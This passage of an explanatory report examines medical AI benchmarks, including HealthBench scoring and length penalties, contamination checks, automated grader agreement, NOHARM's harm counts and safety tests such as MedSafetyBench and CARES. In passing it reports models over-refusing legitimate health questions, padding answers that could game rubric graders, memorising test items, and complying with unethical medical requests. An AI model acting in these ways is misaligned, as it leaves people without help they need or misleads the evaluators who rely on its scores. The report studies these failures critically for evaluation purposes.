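| GPT-4o | 81% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 87% | 39% |
| Phi-4 4B | 82% | 19% |

Every model scored lower without answer options, and the ranking changed. GPT-4.5 fell from first to fifth. GPT-4o rose from 18th to fourth, partly because refusals had lowered its multiple-choice score. Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 4B were less than two points apart with options but 33 points apart without them. Someone choosing a small model for a health chatbot could easily have picked the wrong one from the multiple-choice scores.

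Answer options can help a model recall the answer or find it by elimination. The free-form test was also stricter, because a reply could fail for adding correct advice from a page that the grader hadn't been given. This probably explains only part of the drop. Harris and colleagues used another model to sort the errors, and the main ones were leaving out or contradicting the guidance. They also read some of the o1 replies that contradicted the guidance, and several advised starting or stopping a measure at the wrong time, which could matter to a patient.

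For a human baseline, five people who were not public health specialists answered 600 of the multiple-choice questions, using search engines but no AI tools, and scored 88%. The researchers encouraged them to spend no more than about two minutes on each question. GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1 scored higher without search. But nobody tested people on the free-form version, which is closer to how the public uses a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot's advice is better than a quick search.

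### Contamination and private test data

All these scores assume that the model hasn't seen the questions. If test items get into its training data, which is called contamination, the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Public benchmarks are especially at risk because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web.

Harris and colleagues assumed that the models' training data included some of the guidance behind PubHealthBench. This was acceptable because the benchmark tests knowledge of that guidance. The questions and options were new, so the models in the study could not have memorised them, but later models might have because the benchmark is now public.

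Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether scores fall. Mercor did this for the image version of MedXpertQA with 200 held-out questions. The five models in its published comparison scored 12 to 21 points lower on the new set. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell the most, from 83.5% to 62.7%, and went from first place to third.

Contamination would explain this pattern, but so would harder questions. The unequal falls suggest contamination more strongly, because harder questions alone would probably affect similar models about equally. But each new score is based on only 200 questions, so it has a margin of error of around 7 points. All five new scores are between 60.8% and 64.7%, too close together to rank the models.

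If a question is faulty because it depends on a missing photograph, a model that consistently gives the official answer may have memorised it. A perfect score on MedQA, such as the one OpenEvidence reported for Darwin, may therefore partly reflect luck or memorisation unless the company removed the faulty questions first.

Keeping test data private reduces the risk of contamination and can protect patients' records. In the MedHELM preprint, Bedi and colleagues give both reasons for keeping 14 of their 35 benchmarks private. Another 14 are public, and researchers have to request access to the remaining seven. But outsiders can't check the private questions for errors or repeat the full evaluation. They have to trust the published scores, including on many of the tasks that use real hospital records.

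With Medmarks, by contrast, anyone can download all 30 benchmarks, rerun the tests and inspect the questions, which is how readers can know about the missing photographs. But this openness makes contamination more likely, and public data leaves out much of hospital work. Sophont, the company leading the project, acknowledges that many practical uses need private evaluations.

Some benchmarks use both restricted and open data. *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025) has 87 clinical text tasks, with a separate leaderboard for those whose data is freely accessible, so outsiders can rerun those tasks without access to the restricted records.

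Harris and colleagues kept about 4,000 unused PubHealthBench questions private as a possible hold-out set. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on these, contamination is a likely explanation. The private questions all come from PDF documents, while the public set also draws on web pages, so a fair comparison would use only the public questions that came from PDFs.

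## Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics and automated graders

Two doctors could answer a parent's question in different words and both be right, so a program can't grade written replies by matching them to an answer key. In HealthBench, a language model grades replies using rubric criteria that physicians wrote.

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different rubric criteria, or about ten per conversation. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who together had practised in 60 countries and covered 49 languages and 26 specialties. The users in the conversations include members of the public and health workers. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with AI and took others from sessions in which people tried to expose models' weaknesses. It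 then selected conversations for difficulty, so a score of 60% does not mean that a chatbot gives bad advice 40% of the time in everyday use.

OpenAI describes the conversations as multi-turn, whereas Bedi and colleagues call them single-turn. Both descriptions make sense because the user and the assistant may already have exchanged several messages, while the model under test writes only the next reply. It can ask the user a question, but it never has to use the answer.

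### Conversations by theme, criteria by axis

HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the benchmark that outside researchers can run, lists the number of conversations in each theme.

| Theme | What the conversations test | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapting to local conditions and resources | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handling unclear symptoms or unsettled evidence | 1,071 |
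| Expertise-tailored communication | Matching the reply to what the user already knows | 919 |
| Context seeking | Noticing that important information is missing | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognising an emergency and directing the user to care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Writing notes and working with health records | 477 |
| Response depth | Giving the right amount of detail | 360 |

The criteria have a separate classification, with five axes.

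| Axis | What the criterion judges | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the reply covers what it should | 39% |
| Accuracy | Whether the reply is medically correct | 33% |
| Context awareness | Whether the reply responds to the user's situation | 16% |
| Communication quality | Whether the reply is clear and well worded | 8% |
| Instruction following | Whether the reply does what the user asked, within safe limits | 4% |

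A theme describes the situation, which is the same for the whole conversation. OpenAI attaches the axis, which labels an aspect of quality, to each criterion because one reply can be accurate, incomplete and badly worded at once.

Having both labels helps a developer find the cause of a low score. Suppose two models each score 50% on emergency referrals. One loses most of its points on accuracy because it gets medical facts wrong, so it needs better medical knowledge. The other gets the facts right but loses points on context awareness because it overlooks the user's remark that they live three hours from a hospital, so it needs to take better account of details in users' messages. Theme scores can also explain a middling accuracy score. A model may be accurate in every theme except global health, where the right advice depends on which treatments are available locally.

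The labels "context seeking" and "context awareness" are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Context seeking is a theme that groups conversations in which the user has left out something important. Context awareness is an axis, and its criteria can appear in any theme.

The overall score also gives some skills much more weight than others. Accuracy and completeness make up 72% of the criteria, so the score must depend heavily on whether replies are correct and thorough, though their share of it may differ from 72% because criteria carry different numbers of points. Clear writing counts for much less unless its criteria are worth unusually many points. Among the themes, global health and uncertainty together account for 43% of the conversations, and response depth for only 7%.

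OpenAI also publishes two subsets of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 especially difficult conversations. o3, a leading OpenAI model when the benchmark came out, scored 32% on it. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only criteria about 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. Its scores are less open to dispute, but they cover a narrower range of behaviour.

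### From criteria to a score

The score for one reply is:

score = points for the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

The score's numerator includes the negative points for faults but its denominator does not, so a reply that earns all the positive points and has no faults scores exactly 1.

Suppose a user writes, "I've been sleeping badly since I started my new job. What can I do?" The invented rubric below has four criteria.

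| Criterion | Axis | Points | Does it hold? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends going to bed and getting up at regular times | Accuracy | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| States that coffee late in the evening has no effect on sleep | Accuracy | −6 | Yes | −6 |
| Mentions seeing a doctor if the problem lasts for weeks | Completeness | +5 | No | 0 |
| Asks whether the job involves night shifts | Context awareness | +4 | Yes | 4 |

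The reply earns 7 − 6 + 4 = 5 points. The positive points add up to 7 + 5 + 4 = 16, so the score is 5/16, or 0.31.

To get a score for each axis, the tester applies the same formula to that axis's criteria alone. Accuracy is (7 − 6)/7 = 0.14, completeness is 0/5 = 0 and context awareness is 4/4 = 1. The mean of these three is 0.38, which is higher than the overall score of 0.31 because context awareness, the reply's best axis, counts for a third of the mean but only 4 of the 16 positive points, or a quarter, in the overall score. The average of published axis scores therefore need not equal the published total.

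The example also shows how much one error can lower a score. Without the remark about coffee, the reply would have scored 11/16, or 0.69. A reply containing only that remark would have scored −6/16, or −0.38. Inspect Evals' version keeps negative scores for single conversations, so a harmful reply lowers the model's average more than a useless one does. It then clips the final average to between 0 and 1.

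The automated grader checks each criterion in a separate request containing the conversation, the reply and that criterion, so scoring a single reply may take 10 to 20 requests. It decides whether the criterion holds and gives no partial credit. If the reply had said "see someone if this goes on", the grader would have had to decide whether "someone" meant a doctor, and 5 points would have depended on that decision.

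Inspect Evals uses the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the average score. The software draws a random set of conversations from the results, allowing repeats, and calculates their average score. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the averages shows how much the score might have changed with a different selection of similar conversations. For recent models tested on 250 conversations, the standard error was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The standard error doesn't account for other sources of error, such as consistent grading mistakes on a certain kind of criterion.

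### HealthBench Professional and the latest scores

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer benchmark, tests how capable and safe a model is when clinicians use it, while the original HealthBench covers use by both health workers and the public. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends the newer test for measuring progress among the best models. It reports that in its internal testing, gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on held-out health tests much better than gains on the original did.

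OpenAI also believes that the original HealthBench is nearing a "noise ceiling" for leading models, where the points they still miss have more to do with flaws in the test than with the quality of their replies. For example, physicians may disagree about a criterion, or the grader may misjudge whether a reply meets it. A benchmark can therefore stop being useful well before any model scores 100%.

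The table gives OpenAI's scores for five of its models, on a 100-point scale and adjusted for the length of the replies.

| Model | Professional | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 |

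These figures fit OpenAI's account. The best and worst models are 12.9 points apart on HealthBench Professional but only 2.5 apart on HealthBench and 0.5 apart on Consensus, which is saturated. The wider spread doesn't prove that Professional is a better test, because OpenAI may have trained its newer models with clinicians' questions in mind, and the card omits the internal results that would show whether the gains carry over to other tests. The low scores on HealthBench Hard could mean that models have a lot left to learn, or that many of the difficult conversations have disputed criteria.

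OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with other companies' models on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI first reported a score of 63.4% for Astra and later corrected it to 64.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 56.4%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1%. These comparisons date from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded GPT-6 Astra.

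The comparison needs some caution because OpenAI wrote the benchmark, built the winning model and tested the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. A grader may give higher scores to replies in the style of its own model family. The published scores don't show that this happened, and Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra and Fable 5 are less than four points apart, so someone choosing between them would have good reason to want a second grader from another company, as Medmarks had on some tasks.

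When Anthropic's safeguards blocked a question to Fable 5.1, OpenAI used the answer from Opus 5 instead. The Fable 5.1 score therefore combines answers from two models, and the weaker model may have lowered it. This could partly explain why Fable 5.1 scored lower than its predecessor.

### Do rubrics reward long, cautious answers?

In the MedHELM preprint, Bedi and colleagues criticise HealthBench for favouring "exhaustive, risk-averse responses that maximize safety and completeness". They consider this a useful stress test for a chatbot that advises patients without supervision. But clinicians want an assistant they can question and correct as they work. For example, a doctor who asks for a drug's usual starting dose doesn't need a long list of warnings.

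The formula makes the first half of this criticism plausible. Every added sentence is another chance to meet a positive criterion, and it loses points only if it contains a fault that the rubric lists. Completeness is also the most common axis. Some parts of HealthBench discourage unnecessary length. The response-depth theme, for example, tests whether a model gives the right amount of detail, but it has only 360 conversations.

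Human scores may show the same effect. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote replies without AI. Physicians who could consult OpenAI's models from September 2024 scored 0.31, and those with the April 2025 models scored 0.48, close to the 0.49 that the newer models scored alone. A busy doctor may well write a few sentences that would satisfy a patient but miss most of a ten-point rubric. The 0.13 is therefore a poor expert baseline for the quality of medical judgement, although it does show how much the rubrics differ from the way doctors write unaided.

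OpenAI accepts that longer replies can raise scores without being more useful, and it adjusts for length. A reply of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, has no adjustment. Longer replies lose points for every additional 500 characters and shorter ones gain points at the same rate:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − penalty × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

The length penalty for each 500 characters over the limit is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Astra's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over the 2,000-character limit. The penalty is therefore 1.47 × 2.37, or about 3.5 points, and lowers the score from 68.2 to 64.7. The prompts do not mention the penalty.

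On the original HealthBench, the adjustment changes which model comes first.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

Astra leads Terra on this benchmark only with the adjustment, so its lead depends on the penalty OpenAI chose. A penalty half as large would have put Terra slightly ahead. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional depends much less on the penalty, because the two models wrote replies of nearly the same length. Astra was about four points ahead both before and after the adjustment.

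The adjustment only partly addresses the criticism. In the sleep example, adding the advice about seeing a doctor would earn 5 of the 16 available points, or 31 on a 100-point scale, while using 500 more characters to say it would lose 3. A model that added such paragraphs to all its replies would still raise its average score even if only one in ten met a criterion of that size. The penalty reduces the gain from padding, but a model that guesses well what physicians put in the rubric can still benefit from covering everything.

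A fixed rate also deducts as many points for 500 characters about a dangerous drug interaction as for 500 characters of polite filler, although the useful text should earn those points back. If OpenAI doesn't cap the bonus for short replies, a blank reply on HealthBench Hard would gain almost 16 points. The rule makes sense only for replies of roughly normal length.

The adjustment does not address the other half of the complaint, that rubrics favour risk-averse answers, because an answer like "Please see a doctor" is both short and cautious. To find out whether HealthBench rewards needless caution, a researcher would have to examine the criteria or ask clinicians to compare high-scoring replies with bolder ones. HealthBench Professional may help because its users are clinicians, who presumably have less need for advice to see a doctor.

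Bedi and colleagues had other objections, including that HealthBench uses synthetic data and leaves out much of clinicians' daily structured work, such as reviewing orders and summarising research. But Nigam Shah, a co-author of the MedHELM paper, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each reply against physician-written criteria was "a very good way" to run such tests. Shah called the benchmarks complementary, because HealthBench covers situations outside health systems and MedHELM covers work inside them.

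### What happens when the grader changes

HealthBench tests graders as well as models. The grader test contains more than 60,000 examples, each with a fixed reply, a criterion and several physicians' opinions on whether the reply meets it. The grader gives its own verdict, and the tester compares this with the physicians' majority view.

Macro F1 measures agreement. It is the average of two F1 scores, the measure used for billing codes, with one calculated for the "met" verdicts and one for the "not met" verdicts. Simple percentage agreement would overrate some graders. Suppose physicians decide that replies meet 90 of 100 criteria. A grader that always answers "met" would agree with them 90% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of only 0.47.

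Inspect Evals tried three inexpensive graders on this test, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and found no statistically significant difference between them. The developers therefore kept GPT-4o mini, although they acknowledged it was outdated. They then compared their results with the scores OpenAI originally published.

| Model | OpenAI's published score | Score with GPT-4o mini as grader | Conversations in the rerun |
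|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 | 5,000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 | 5,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 | 250 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 | 250 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 250 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the weaker ones scored higher in the rerun and the stronger ones scored lower, so the gap between top and bottom shrank from 0.44 to 0.29. The two subsets show the same pattern. On HealthBench Hard, where scores are low, all three models that Inspect Evals tested scored higher than in OpenAI's results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.21. On Consensus, where models meet most of the criteria, the same three had error rates of 19% to 22%, compared with 8% to 12% in OpenAI's results.

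Random grading errors would pull scores towards the middle and make models look more alike. If a grader got one verdict in ten wrong, a model that really met 95% of the criteria would appear to meet 86%, because the grader would miss some of its successes and credit a few of its failures. A model that really met 10% would appear to meet 18%.

Other differences could have contributed, since most of the reruns used only 250 conversations and Inspect Evals had to use a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But with standard errors of about 2 points, an unusual sample of conversations is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points or more. Scores from different graders shouldn't go in the same ranking. The similar results of the three inexpensive graders on the test against physicians are weak reassurance, since they could all have made mistakes at about the same rate.

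### How well a jury agrees with clinicians

MedHELM's rubrics each apply to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. A jury of three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, grades the replies. Each model rates a reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the reply's score is the mean of the nine ratings.

Bedi and colleagues chose jurors from three companies so that no single developer's biases would dominate. But all three jurors were also among the nine models tested, so each helped score its own answers. Averaging their scores reduces any favouritism but doesn't remove it, and the other six models had no such advantage.

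Using a jury is also expensive. Bedi and colleagues estimate that testing all nine models on 35 benchmarks cost at most $11,739. The jury accounted for about 62% of that, even though only 13 of the benchmarks had open-ended answers. For GPT-4o mini, answering the questions cost up to $39 and grading the answers up to $766. Clinicians would have cost far more, so it matters whether the jury can replace them.

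To find out, the researchers asked 20 clinicians to rate a sample of replies on the same three qualities, with at least two rating each reply. The sample had 31 replies from ACI-Bench, which tests writing clinical notes, and 25 from MEDIQA-QA, which tests answering patients' questions.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It compares how much the replies differ from one another with how much the raters disagree about them. If the raters see the same differences between replies, the ICC is close to 1. If their ratings have nothing to do with each other, it is around 0. The version in the MedHELM study is:

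ICC = (variation between replies − disagreement between raters) ÷ variation between replies

Before calculating agreement between raters, Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to have the same average and spread. A strict clinician and a generous one can then count as agreeing perfectly if they rank the replies in the same order, with similar gaps between scores.

In an invented example, two raters score three replies. After rescaling, the first rater's scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the second's are 0, 1 and −1. They agree on the worst reply but not on the best. The variation between replies is 1.5 and the disagreement is 0.5, so the ICC is (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.67. The ordinary correlation between the raters is only 0.5. The ICC is higher because this version measures the reliability of the two raters' average, which is more reliable than either rater alone.

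The table shows the study's results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. ROUGE-L and BERTScore are older automated measures that compare a reply with a reference answer, based on matching sequences of words for ROUGE-L and similar meanings for BERTScore.

| Compared with clinicians | Both tests | ACI-Bench | MEDIQA-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) |
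| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.34 (0–0.71) |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) |
| Another clinician | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury agreed with clinicians more (0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43), and that it was a valid stand-in for them. The results don't support a claim that strong. The study covered only 56 replies, and the clinicians' confidence interval lies entirely inside the jury's, so the jury's true figure could be well above the clinicians' or far below it. Showing that a difference of 0.04 was real would probably take thousands of replies.

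The results for each test are no more convincing than the overall result. The jury did better than clinicians on patients' questions but worse on clinical notes, so its overall lead depends on how many replies came from each test. An older measure agreed with the clinicians more closely than the jury did on each test. These gaps are also well within the margin of error, but they leave little evidence that the jury is better than a much cheaper method when a reference answer is available.

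The comparison also favors the jury, because the researchers compared the jury with the average rating of the clinicians who scored each reply, but compared clinicians with one another in pairs. An average is easier to match than one clinician's ratings because individual quirks partly cancel out. If any two clinicians have an ICC of 0.43, a third clinician compared with the average of those two should reach about 0.5, assuming all three agree with one another equally well. On that fairer comparison, the jury's 0.47 would be no better than a clinician's score and might be slightly worse.

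A more modest conclusion would be that the jury's ratings have some relation to clinicians' ratings, and that this small study found no clear sign that the jury's are worse than one more clinician's. That may be enough to spot large differences between models, but it isn't enough to rank models that are a few hundredths apart, especially on the other 11 open-ended benchmarks, where nobody compared the jury with clinicians. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only two benchmarks and that more clinician ratings would strengthen the estimates.

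The level of agreement between clinicians may be the more important finding. An ICC of 0.43 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.27 between two clinicians. When experts differ this much, there is no firm standard for judging a grader, and a grader that agreed closely with one clinician would have to disagree with another. The clinicians may have disagreed partly because of the questions they were asked, since rating a reply's completeness from 1 to 5 depends much more on personal taste than checking whether it mentions seeing a doctor. Bedi and colleagues suggest that rubrics written for each question, as in HealthBench, could work better than their own general ones.

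Specific criteria don't remove all the disagreement, because physicians still have to decide which criteria to write and how many points each is worth. One physician might give the question about night shifts 4 points and another might leave it out, so the score depends on who wrote the rubric even if the grader applies it perfectly.

### Automated grading in biology

Biosecurity testers have the same problem as health testers. Experts who can judge a long answer about laboratory work are scarce and expensive, and developers release new models every few months. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the grading in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a study from the American research organisation RAND.

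Researchers had 11 models answer questions about biology and write step-by-step instructions for common dual-use laboratory techniques. An automated grader scored the instructions with rubrics the researchers had written. Models that were better at general reasoning tended to do better on this test, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus got the highest scores. Both are now several generations old, so the grading method is more interesting today than the ranking.

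In preliminary checks, the automated grader applied the rubrics about as well as human experts. Persaud and colleagues took this as a sign that automated tests of dangerous capabilities may be feasible, which would reduce the need for slow and costly studies with people. They also said they need to study the grader's accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions. That caution seems right, particularly given that the MedHELM study based a similar claim of parity on very few replies.

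A grader that matches the experts perfectly can apply the rubric, but that doesn't show that high-scoring instructions would work. In a health rubric, a reply that meets 80% of the criteria is usually fairly good. Instructions that are 80% right may fail if the missing part is essential, or still work if it is a minor detail. Testers would need to compare rubric scores with the results people get when they follow the instructions, and for hazardous work they can do this only with harmless substitutes.

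Grading errors also have different consequences in the two fields. A lenient grader makes a health chatbot look safer than it is, but in biosecurity it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a developer to add safeguards that hinder ordinary researchers. A strict grader is the greater worry in biosecurity because it could hide a real capability. Testers can reduce this risk by having experts read a sample of the low-scoring answers as well as the alarming ones.

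Persaud and colleagues say that their rubrics still have to address the order of steps and the clarity of the instructions. For example, a rubric for a bread recipe might give points for kneading the dough, letting it rise and baking it. Instructions that put the baking first would get full marks, but nobody could make bread from them. The rubric-writer can add a criterion for order, but that criterion needs enough points to outweigh the marks for the individual steps, and a recipe with many steps has many possible wrong orders.

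## Testing for harmful health advice and for mental health crises

An average score can hide rare, serious mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 100 health questions, and a grader marks each answer out of 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 100, each scoring 80 | 95, each scoring 84 |
| Severely harmful answers | None | 5, each scoring 4 |
| Mean score | 80 | 80 |

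Suppose models A and B have the same mean score, but model B gives five answers that could put someone in hospital and makes up for them by being slightly better on most questions. Patients would presumably prefer model A, but the mean score doesn't show this. Rubrics with negative points, like HealthBench's, only partly solve the problem, because a model can lose points for a dangerous answer and regain them elsewhere.

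Testers who count harmful answers have to decide how serious each mistake is and look for missing advice as well as wrong advice. If someone asks about a wasp sting, recommending an unnecessary scan is an error of commission, while failing to mention that trouble breathing is an emergency is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to notice because an incomplete answer can read as well as a complete one.

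### How NOHARM counts harm

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) counts both kinds of error. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues took 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They changed details to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then chose ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The 100 cases and their 1,000 variants make up the benchmark's 1,100 tasks.

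To build the scoring lists, the researchers had eight language models suggest good and bad actions for every case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The model should recommend it | Leaving it out (mild at 7, moderate at 8, severe at 9) |
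| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 | The model should not recommend it | Recommending it (severe at 1, moderate at 2, mild at 3) |

An error is severe only if all three doctors rated it that way. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

An automated grader finds the actions in a model's answer and matches them to the list. The main score is F1, the combination of precision and recall that MedHELM uses for billing codes. Here, mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. In the wasp example, suppose the list contains a cold compress (rated 7), an explanation of when to call an ambulance (9) and the unnecessary scan (3). An answer that recommends the compress and the scan has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/25, so its F1 is 0.07. An answer that explains when to call an ambulance and recommends the scan, but omits the compress, scores 0.96. With equal weights, both would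 score 0.50.

Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they produced stable rankings of models, so the 24 doesn't estimate how much worse a severe error is for a patient. The share of cases with a severe error doesn't depend on the weights and is easier to interpret.

### What NOHARM found

The main results cover 20 language models and four AI tools for clinicians, which search medical references before they answer. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among the four. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

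For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. It made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any of the language models, so by this measure even the weakest model's advice was better than none. However, most patients in these cases would also have had a doctor's advice.

Wu and colleagues also gave 101 generalist doctors six cases each. The doctors did better with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations alone. This suggests that doctors and models miss different things. The scoring favors the models, however, because it rewards complete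 written answers, as HealthBench's does.

The same issue affects the high share of omissions. Wu and colleagues found that their strict grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items were counselling and follow-up, and it may not have been clear to a model or a doctor that the question called for them. General-purpose models also did better when the prompt asked for completeness, so some of their omissions came from how they answer by default rather than from a lack of knowledge. A patient who gets the default answer still misses the omitted advice. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the rankings, which barely changed when the researchers penalised long answers.

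Every model did worse on the altered cases, even though the right advice was the same. A model that gives good advice on one description of a problem may therefore miss something when a patient mentions an irrelevant old illness. The clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the general models.

The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and nobody acted on the answers, so these percentages don't measure how often models harm patients. A second study, led by physicians and cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), found that 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions were unsafe. The two studies used different questions and definitions of harm, so the similar range may be a coincidence.

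### Few cases and disagreeing raters

A hundred cases is a small sample for measuring rare events. If a model made no severe errors on 100 independent cases, its true rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 3%. The 1,000 variants add less information than 1,000 independent cases would, because a model that fails a case tends to fail its variants too. After a standard statistical correction for the correlation that Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to roughly 115 to 185 independent cases. That is enough to distinguish a model that makes severe errors in 3% of cases from one that makes them in 25%, but not from one that makes them in 5%.

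Severity also depends on the raters. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate, but they count three ratings as agreeing if they are within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would count as agreement, although they mean that leaving out the action is a mild, a moderate and a severe error. The doctors therefore agreed more about what to do than about how much harm a mistake would cause. More reassuringly, the ratings were identical or nearly so in 84% of cases. The count of severe errors is also conservative, because an error counts as severe only if the raters are unanimous.

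The automated grader seems reliable at its narrow job of judging whether an answer contains a particular action. On 1,410 of these decisions, its agreement with doctors was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The doctors' agreement with one another was 0.78. Graders from Anthropic and Google gave similar results, and both still rated OpenAI's models highest.

Automated graders do much worse when they have to give an overall score. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research by Nasser in which different language models barely agreed on absolute scores (0.042 on a similar scale), although each model was consistent with itself. A count of severe errors based on one grader's overall impressions could therefore change completely with a different grader.

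### Requests that a model should decline

The doctors' questions in NOHARM are all legitimate, so the right response is always to help. MedSafetyBench and CARES test how models respond to requests for unethical or dangerous medical help.

MedSafetyBench, published by Tessa Han and colleagues in 2024, has 1,800 harmful requests, each with an example of a safe response. The requests are organised by the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics, which cover duties such as honesty, competent care and respect for patients' privacy. An invented example of a request that would break the privacy principle is, "Help me look up my neighbour's test results on the clinic's computer." The benchmark measures how far a model complies with such requests, so a lower score is better. Han and colleagues found that the medical models publicly available at the time did not meet their safety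 standard, and that extra training on the benchmark's examples made them safer without reducing their medical ability.

CARES, which Sijia Chen and colleagues released in 2025, has more than 18,000 prompts based on eight principles of medical safety. It sorts the prompts into four levels of harm. The lowest level is for harmless prompts, which would include a question about how clinics keep records private. Graders classify each response as accepting the request, answering with caution or refusing, and the score depends on whether the response suits the prompt's level of harm. Chen and colleagues found that models helped with some harmful requests and refused some safe ones.

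The harmless level detects over-refusal. On NOHARM, a model that refused everything would get the same result as the imaginary system that recommends nothing, so over-refusal in medicine is a form of harm by omission. A developer needs both kinds of test, because one can infer little about the quality of a model's ordinary advice from a good result on MedSafetyBench, or about how it treats someone with bad intentions from a good result on NOHARM.

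### Conversations with people in distress

In a mental health crisis, a model may have to notice a risk that the user hasn't stated. It can also cause harm slowly, for example by agreeing with a false belief a little more in each reply, and tests that use single questions and answers can't detect slow harm.

OpenAI released its open benchmark MentalHealthBench on September 23, 2026, after working with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria. The new benchmark also covers more ordinary conversations, such as those about everyday stress or supporting a friend. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. That would be about four criteria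 per conversation, compared with about ten in HealthBench. The users include teenagers, adults and carers.

OpenAI has a separate set of tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. They cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, which means depending on the chatbot for emotional support. OpenAI's earlier tests, described in its 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, used long, fixed conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. They tested whether a model could recover from those mistakes. With a simulated user, the model has to deal with the effects of its own replies. If it reassures someone too readily at the start, the conversation may go worse later.

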